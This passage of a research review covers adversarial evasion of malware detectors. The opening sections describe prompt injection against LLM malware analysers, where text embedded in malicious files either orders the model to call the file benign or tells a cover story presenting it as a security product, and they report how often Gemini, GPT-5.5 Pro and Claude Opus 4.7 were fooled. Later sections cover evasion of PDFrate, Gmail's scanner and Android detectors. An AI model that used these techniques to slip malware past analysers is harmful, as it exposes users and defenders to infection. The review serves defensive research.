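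The obvious attack is to include an instruction telling the model to call the file benign. Check Point Research found a malware prototype in 2025 that tried this, and the model it tested detected the attempt. Choi and colleagues tried it with 35 files, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classified none of them as benign. They then tried a less direct attack, adding text that described the program as a legitimate security product and gave innocent reasons for its suspicious features. The program never executes this text, and the summary still contains everything that had made the program look suspicious.

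They began with 50 malicious Windows programs and kept the 35 that Gemini had labelled malicious before any changes. The table shows how many of these 35 got each verdict after the change.

| Model | Benign | Any verdict other than malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 |

The story misled Gemini almost every time. The other two models never labelled a file benign, but they often labelled files "suspicious" rather than malicious, which could delay their review by an analyst who looks at malicious files first. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes treated the story as a warning sign, on the grounds that real products rarely contain text defending them to people who analyse software.

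The last column may exaggerate the effect on GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Choi and colleagues chose the 35 files by Gemini's original verdicts and counted any other label after the change as a downgrade. A file therefore counts even if GPT-5.5 Pro had rated it only suspicious from the start. In their analysis of confidence scores, they mention nine files that this model rated suspicious both before and after the change, though some may not be among the 35.

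The success of the attack depended on how well the story fitted the program. In a separate comparison, Gemini classified 40.0% of the files as benign when given a general claim that the file was harmless, and 82.9% when given a story that accounted for the suspicious features. Many Windows spying programs record the screen and monitor other software, as real security products do. The story was less convincing for 40 malicious Linux programs, which mostly resembled software for taking over household devices. Gemini classified 16 of them as benign, but the other two models almost always still classified them as malicious.

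Choi and colleagues did not run the altered programs. They argue that the programs must behave as before because the attack did not change their code. That is probably true of most files, but PhantomCall's failures came partly from malware that stopped working when a new section moved its data. Some of the 30 files counted as successes might not work for the same reason. On the other hand, the attack used one fixed text and one attempt per file. An attacker who adjusted the text after seeing the verdict could probably succeed more often.

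Newer models, which Choi and colleagues did not test, have since replaced all three. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the oldest model in the comparison and by far the easiest to fool, so the 30 successes may be weak evidence about current models. The other two models' downgrades are a better guide to what might persist.

### Telling the model what to distrust

As a defence, Choi and colleagues changed the model's instructions to warn it that an attacker controls the text, section names and metadata in a file. They also told it to treat any claims in a file about the file itself as unverified. The instructions did not mention this particular attack. In a new run on Gemini, the number of benign verdicts fell from 29 to 15 out of 35.

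Even with an explicit warning, the model accepted the story for 43% of the files. Choi and colleagues recommend that the extraction tool check what it can, for example by verifying a program's digital signature, and mark each claim as confirmed, contradicted or unknown. They did not build these checks or test the warning on benign programs. A real security product also contains text that describes it as a security product, so a model that discounts such descriptions might raise false alarms.

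Asking several models could also help. In this experiment, a majority vote of the three would never have produced a benign verdict, since only Gemini gave one. But the vote would have failed to label at least 21 of the 35 files malicious, because Gemini and GPT-5.5 Pro both gave those files a milder label. Bai, Jelodar and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Malware Family Classification using Weighted Hierarchical Ensembles of Large Language Models*, combine four models in a similar way to decide which family a malicious program belongs to. They weight each model by its accuracy on 200 programs that experts had labelled. But accuracy on ordinary files is a poor guide to which model an attacker can fool, as the versions of the PDF object graph classifier showed.

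### Where a detector goes wrong

These attacks exploit different weaknesses, so a defence against one may do nothing against another. It helps to compare the detector's input before and after the attack.

Sometimes the detector gets an inaccurate description of the file. PDFrate missed names that Tong and colleagues had disguised, although the PDF reader recognised them. In Malaika's example of the stolen text messages, the call graph lacks a connection that exists when the app runs. Better features can't fix this while the extractor misreads the file. The remedy is to process the file as the victim's machine would, or to run it.

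In other cases the features describe the file accurately, but the attack has changed the measured property without changing the program's behaviour. When MalGuise splits a block, MalGraph correctly counts one more block, but the number and arrangement of blocks are not determined by what the program does. Xu and colleagues identified the same problem in PDFrate's font count, and their proposal addresses it directly. The CreateFile example suggests fixing it by giving equivalent pieces of code the same feature value.

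ALIBI succeeds even though the description is accurate and still contains all the evidence of malice. Gemini's input showed which system functions the program used, but its output gave innocent explanations for them. A conserved feature would not have helped, since the attacker had no need to change it. A defence has to stop unverified claims from outweighing observed facts in the detector's decision, much as MalSets stops benign features from cancelling malicious ones.

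PhantomCall succeeded against SAFE+GNN mostly for the same reason as ALIBI. The malicious functions were still in the graph, but thousands of trivial ones outweighed them. Even a detector that recognised Decode and Send as malicious would have failed if it had averaged them with all the other functions.

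## Shared benchmarks and observation of deployed detectors

Each attack described so far was tested with its own files, detectors and thresholds, so a reader can't rank the defences by comparing papers. A competition can standardise these choices. The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), an EU project, organised one for an IEEE conference in April 2025. Its *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* supplied the apps and the test code, and entrants ran the tests on their own detectors and submitted the results. Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà won one of the three tracks, and their paper *DeepTrust* (2025) describes their detector and reports the competition's outcome.

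### The Android competition

Entrants trained their detectors on the same 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The robustness tests used 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022, and a detector that flagged more than 1% of the benign apps could not take part.

The track that DeepTrust won used a feature-space attack. Detectors had to use all or some of the features of Drebin, the linear Android classifier that Pierazzi and colleagues had attacked. The training apps contained 1,461,078 of these features. The simulated attacker knew the features and saw each detector's score, but did not know how the detector worked. It could change up to 25, 50 or 100 features per app, and could add some types of feature but not remove them. Its genetic search, similar to EvadeML's, started from features of benign apps, then combined and mutated lists of changes, favouring those that lowered the score.

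In another track, an attack program altered real apps, again with a limit of 100 features. It tried changes such as adding a permission or disguising the name of a component, and discarded any that stopped the app from building. Checking that an app builds is a weaker test than EvadeML's sandbox, because an app can still build after losing its malicious behaviour. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues don't mention running the altered apps.

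The table shows the share of malicious apps that each detector caught. DeepTrust's result on real apps is unofficial because its developers did not enter that track.

| Detector | False positive rate | No attack | 25 features | 50 features | 100 features | Real apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
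| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% | 3.8% |

SecSVM spreads its weight over more features than Drebin does, and SVM-CB limits the weight of features that are unstable over time. C-PCT is a neural network trained on new apps with a method meant to preserve the previous version's correct classifications.

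DeepTrust caught more than three times as much malware as the runner-up when the attacker could change 100 features, but it still missed four apps in five. It also used almost all of the permitted false alarms, while SecSVM used less than half and might have caught more with a lower threshold. (The paper's introduction gives DeepTrust's lead on real apps as 217%. The correct figure is 117%, as its results section says.)

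The other detectors ranked differently under the two attacks. C-PCT caught almost nothing after 100 changes to its feature vectors, yet on real apps it caught three times as much malware as SecSVM. A defender who relied on the feature-space results would have picked SecSVM, which did worse against this attack on real apps.

The real-app track let entrants extract any features from the app file, including call graphs or attempts to summarise what the code does, but Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues name no entry that used richer features than Drebin's. The detectors in the table differ in how they learn, so the competition compares training methods fairly but can't show whether semantic features would have done better. It also covered only static detectors, which left out runtime behaviour.

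The remaining track measured how well detectors coped with newer apps, without deliberate attacks. Plain Drebin came first, although it was the worst detector under attack. DeepTrust came second and C-PCT last.

### How much the competition's attackers adapted

DeepTrust combines two neural networks, both trained on altered feature vectors, one more heavily than the other. It flags an app if the more heavily trained network gives a score of at least 0.78 or the other gives at least 0.5. If neither happens but the more heavily trained network's score is between 0.5 and 0.78, the result depends on an anomaly detector.

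The attacker sees the score of only one network at a time. Suppose an app scores 0.80 on the heavily trained network and 0.95 on the other, and DeepTrust reports 0.80. The attacker then makes progress by lowering the first score to 0.76, but DeepTrust switches to the other network and reports 0.95. A search guided by the reported score will tend to discard the change.

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues see this unpredictability as a strength of the design. It may also mean that the results depend on the attacker not knowing about the design. Their code is public, so an attacker could train copies of both networks and look for changes that lower both scores. That attack and EvadeHC, which doesn't use the score, would be obvious tests, but neither was part of the competition.

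The attacker in the real-app track knew even less, since it had no knowledge of the model or its features. It could use the score to adjust its choices to each detector, but the organisers had fixed its list of possible changes in advance, without targeting any particular defence. DeepTrust lost only 8 of its 979 detections to this attack. This is good evidence that DeepTrust can withstand a general-purpose search, but weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who studied it first.

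The attack stayed the same, and the defenders could adapt to it. DeepTrust's developers chose their training settings partly by measuring detection under feature-space attacks with the competition's limits of 25, 50 and 100 changes. In Tong and colleagues' game, the defender instead moves first and the attacker responds.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows why equal false positive rates matter. It compared a sequence of two networks with an average of the same two, this time without enforcing the 1% limit. With 25 changes, the most robust sequence caught 40.1% of the malware and the average caught 21.3%. But the sequence also flagged 83 of the 5,000 benign apps, compared with 26 for the average, so some of its gain may have come from flagging more apps of every kind.

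### The online PDFrate service

Competitions use detectors that their developers have prepared for an attack. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, a detector already in public use. In 2014, anyone could upload a PDF to the PDFrate website and get back the file's score.

Šrndić and Laskov took 100 malicious files from Contagio, the archive on which this version of PDFrate had been trained. PDFrate gave all but three a score of 100%. They then inserted text into a part of each file that PDF readers skip but PDFrate's pattern search reads. This let them change 68 of the 202 features, of which they could set 35 freely and only increase the other 33. The original contents did not move, so the exploit should have worked as before, and an external analysis service still classified all the files as malicious.

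They chose the insertions offline, using classifiers they had trained themselves, and uploaded only the finished files. When they knew the features but not PDFrate's training data or algorithm, their better attack lowered the median score to about 33%. When they knew all three, the median fell to 28%. PDFrate's developers had set no official threshold, but with a threshold of 50%, five of the six attacks would have got at least three quarters of the files accepted.

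The small difference between 33% and 28% suggests that once attackers knew the features, keeping the model secret would have done very little to protect PDFrate. Keeping the features secret might have helped more, although Šrndić and Laskov's attack worked without a third of them.

Šrndić and Laskov also tested Smutz and Stavrou's defence, which trains PDFrate on examples of an expected attack. On a local copy of PDFrate, the defence worked against that attack, but accuracy fell below 10% against Šrndić and Laskov's own attack. The expected attack, which fakes the most important features, had been highly effective in feature space but had little effect when they built real files, because they could control only five of the ten features involved and changing one often altered others.

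This is unusually clear field evidence about features taken from content that PDF readers ignore. The insertion added only such content, so the scores must have fallen because PDFrate read it. A parser that skipped this content would stop the attack, and Šrndić and Laskov concede that such insertions are easy to spot. They thought an attacker could hide them by rewriting the file in place, but did not test this.

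Two years before Xu and colleagues did, they also called for features that represent the cause of an attack instead of its side effects. Their examples were short sequences of bytes in exploit code and of symbols in scripts. These are closer to the malicious code than a font count is, but they are still syntax, and an attacker can often produce the same behaviour with different bytes.

### Two small changes and Gmail's scanner

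Xu also tested some of his files on Gmail, which scans attachments for malware, but the 2016 paper does not include this test. *Archive for the 'Adversarial Machine Learning' Category* (2017), a collection of posts from Evans's UVA Security Research Group at the University of Virginia, reports that only 3 of the 500 variants made to evade Hidost got past Gmail. The same variants had been very effective against PDFrate, so Gmail at first looked much more secure than PDFrate.

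It had a different weakness. From those three files and some manual tests, Xu found two simple changes that worked far more often. One was a trivial edit to the script that did not affect its behaviour, and the other added padding to the file. Conference slides by Xu and colleagues give two success rates, 135 of 380 files and then 179 of 380, or 47.1%. *Classifiers Under Attack* (Evans, 2016) shows the higher figure next to both changes, so the lower one probably belongs to one change alone. The slides don't explain why there were 380 files instead of 500.

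The edit would not have changed a feature that described the script's effect, so Gmail's verdict on these files must have depended on a more superficial feature, such as the script's exact text or the file's size. The test can't identify which, because nobody outside Google knew how the scanner worked or even how much of it used machine learning. The test also dates from 2016 and doesn't show how Gmail's scanner works today.

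Evans concluded in the same talk that classifier features "are not intrinsic to malicious behavior". The Gmail test supports this for about half of the files. The other half remained blocked after two crude changes, and the sources don't report a search against Gmail like the one EvadeML ran against PDFrate.

### Detecting malware by its behaviour on users' machines

A record of what a program does as it runs is the most direct evidence of behaviour that a detector can get. Researchers usually collect these records in sandboxes, and detectors trained and tested on them often catch about 95% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%.

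*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines malware detection outside the sandbox. It uses records that an antivirus company collected from programs on its customers' Windows computers in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The data contain about a million execution records from 25,000 benign programs and 900 malicious ones. Each record lists actions such as creating a file, starting a process or changing the registry. Kaya and colleagues also gathered records from two commercial sandboxes for programs of the same period and converted both sets to one format.

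They trained three kinds of neural network on programs seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones. The table shows the best results at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Records used for training | Records used for testing | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | about 95% |
| Sandbox | Users' machines | about 17% |
| Users' machines | Users' machines | about 49% |
| Sandbox, with improved training | Users' machines | about 22% |
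| Users' machines, with improved training | Users' machines | about 52% |

The test on users' machines had around 400 malicious programs and 8,100 benign ones. The detector trained in a sandbox would catch about 70 of the malicious programs and raise about 80 false alarms. The one trained on users' machines would catch nearly 200 with the same number of false alarms. Even these detection figures may be slightly too high, because Kaya and colleagues had so little malware that they used the test data to choose among model settings.

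An antivirus product first checks a program with signatures and other static methods, and watches its behaviour only if those are inconclusive. The company's records cover only programs that reached this last stage, and the malicious ones had already infected real machines. The 49% is the share of these malicious programs that a behavioural detector would catch, so the drop does not mean that antivirus products miss half of all malware.

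### Why the sandbox results did not carry over

Part of the difference comes from the programs tested. About 24% of the malware on users' machines belonged to no known family, compared with about 5% in the sandbox collection, and such malware is harder to detect. When Kaya and colleagues matched the mix of families in the sandbox test to that on users' machines, detection fell from 93.2% to 63.2%, even though the records still came from a sandbox. The benign programs on users' machines were also harder to classify. Many were updates to Microsoft's Defender antivirus, which look suspicious because they make sensitive changes to a computer.

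Earlier studies often removed programs on which antivirus products disagreed. Doing the same here would have raised the measured detection rate on users' machines from 49.5% to 66.9% without improving the detector.

The rest of the difference comes mainly from where the programs ran. In one sandbox, 3% of the training programs touched a file associated with Spotify, and all of them were malware. On users' machines, 0.2% of programs did so, and none were malware. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 such artefacts and attribute them to the sandboxes' configuration and preinstalled apps. A detector trained on data from that sandbox could learn to treat Spotify files as a sign of malware, much as PDFrate did with missing fonts.

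Some malware stops early when it recognises a sandbox, and the very short record it leaves is another misleading signal. Detectors learned to associate short records with malware, which made them look more accurate in sandbox tests. On a user's machine, the malware keeps running, so the signal disappears and the detectors perform worse.

Benign programs also behave differently in sandboxes than on users' machines, for ordinary reasons. On users' machines, the launcher for the game platform Roblox mostly either downloaded a long list of files or started a game. One sandbox recorded only the download, and the other recorded almost nothing, probably because it had no internet access. Neither recorded a game starting, because nobody was there to click.

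These results raise a problem for semantic features that does not come up when a detector reads only the file. A behavioural feature has the value $\phi(z, m)$, where $z$ is the program and $m$ is the machine it runs on, so it can change with $m$ even if the attacker leaves every byte of $z$ alone. A feature that is hard to change on one machine may be absent on another.

Kaya and colleagues tried to reduce this dependence by training the detector to give the same score to different records of the same program, which favours features that hold across machines. Combined with better-chosen or less rigid training labels and samples, this produced gains of only three to five percentage points, shown in the last two rows of the table.

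Kaya and colleagues' study of the ransomware WannaCry shows that a behavioural detector may also recognise malware by traits other than the harm it does. Nearly all the records from users' machines contained a known sign of WannaCry infection, and the detector gave these an average score of 97%. The few without one still averaged 52%, compared with 13% for benign programs. The researchers consider this useful, because the detector can flag malware whose attack has failed or not yet begun. But to do so it must rely on other traits of the program, which attackers may be able to change more easily than the encryption of a victim's files.

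The study did not include an attack designed against these detectors. Kaya and colleagues could find fewer than 10% of the program files, so they could not compare behavioural features with static ones on the same programs. The low detection rates are therefore a reason to be cautious about sandbox tests, but they don't show that static features would have done better on the same malware.

### Attempted and successful evasion in the wild

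Field evidence of successful evasion would need to show that a real attacker changed a file to avoid a detector, that the detector missed the file because of that change, and that the file still did harm. The malware in Kaya and colleagues' data had got past the company's earlier checks and infected real computers, but nobody knows how much of it attackers had disguised and how much was simply new.

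Sandbox checks are clearer evidence of intent to evade, because an attacker who adds one is trying to avoid automated analysis, though not necessarily a machine-learning classifier. Kaya and colleagues cite estimates ranging from 40% to 80% for the share of malware with some form of sandbox evasion.

The criminals Microsoft described obtained valid signing certificates, but this does not show whether a particular detector then accepted their files.

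Malware has also begun to carry text meant for the AI models that analyse it. Check Point Research found a prototype, but it did not fool the model that Check Point tested, so it is evidence only of an attempt. Choi and colleagues succeeded against Gemini, but in a laboratory. To show that either approach works in the wild, an investigator would need a deployed detector's verdict on a file containing such text, and ideally its verdict on the same file with the text removed.
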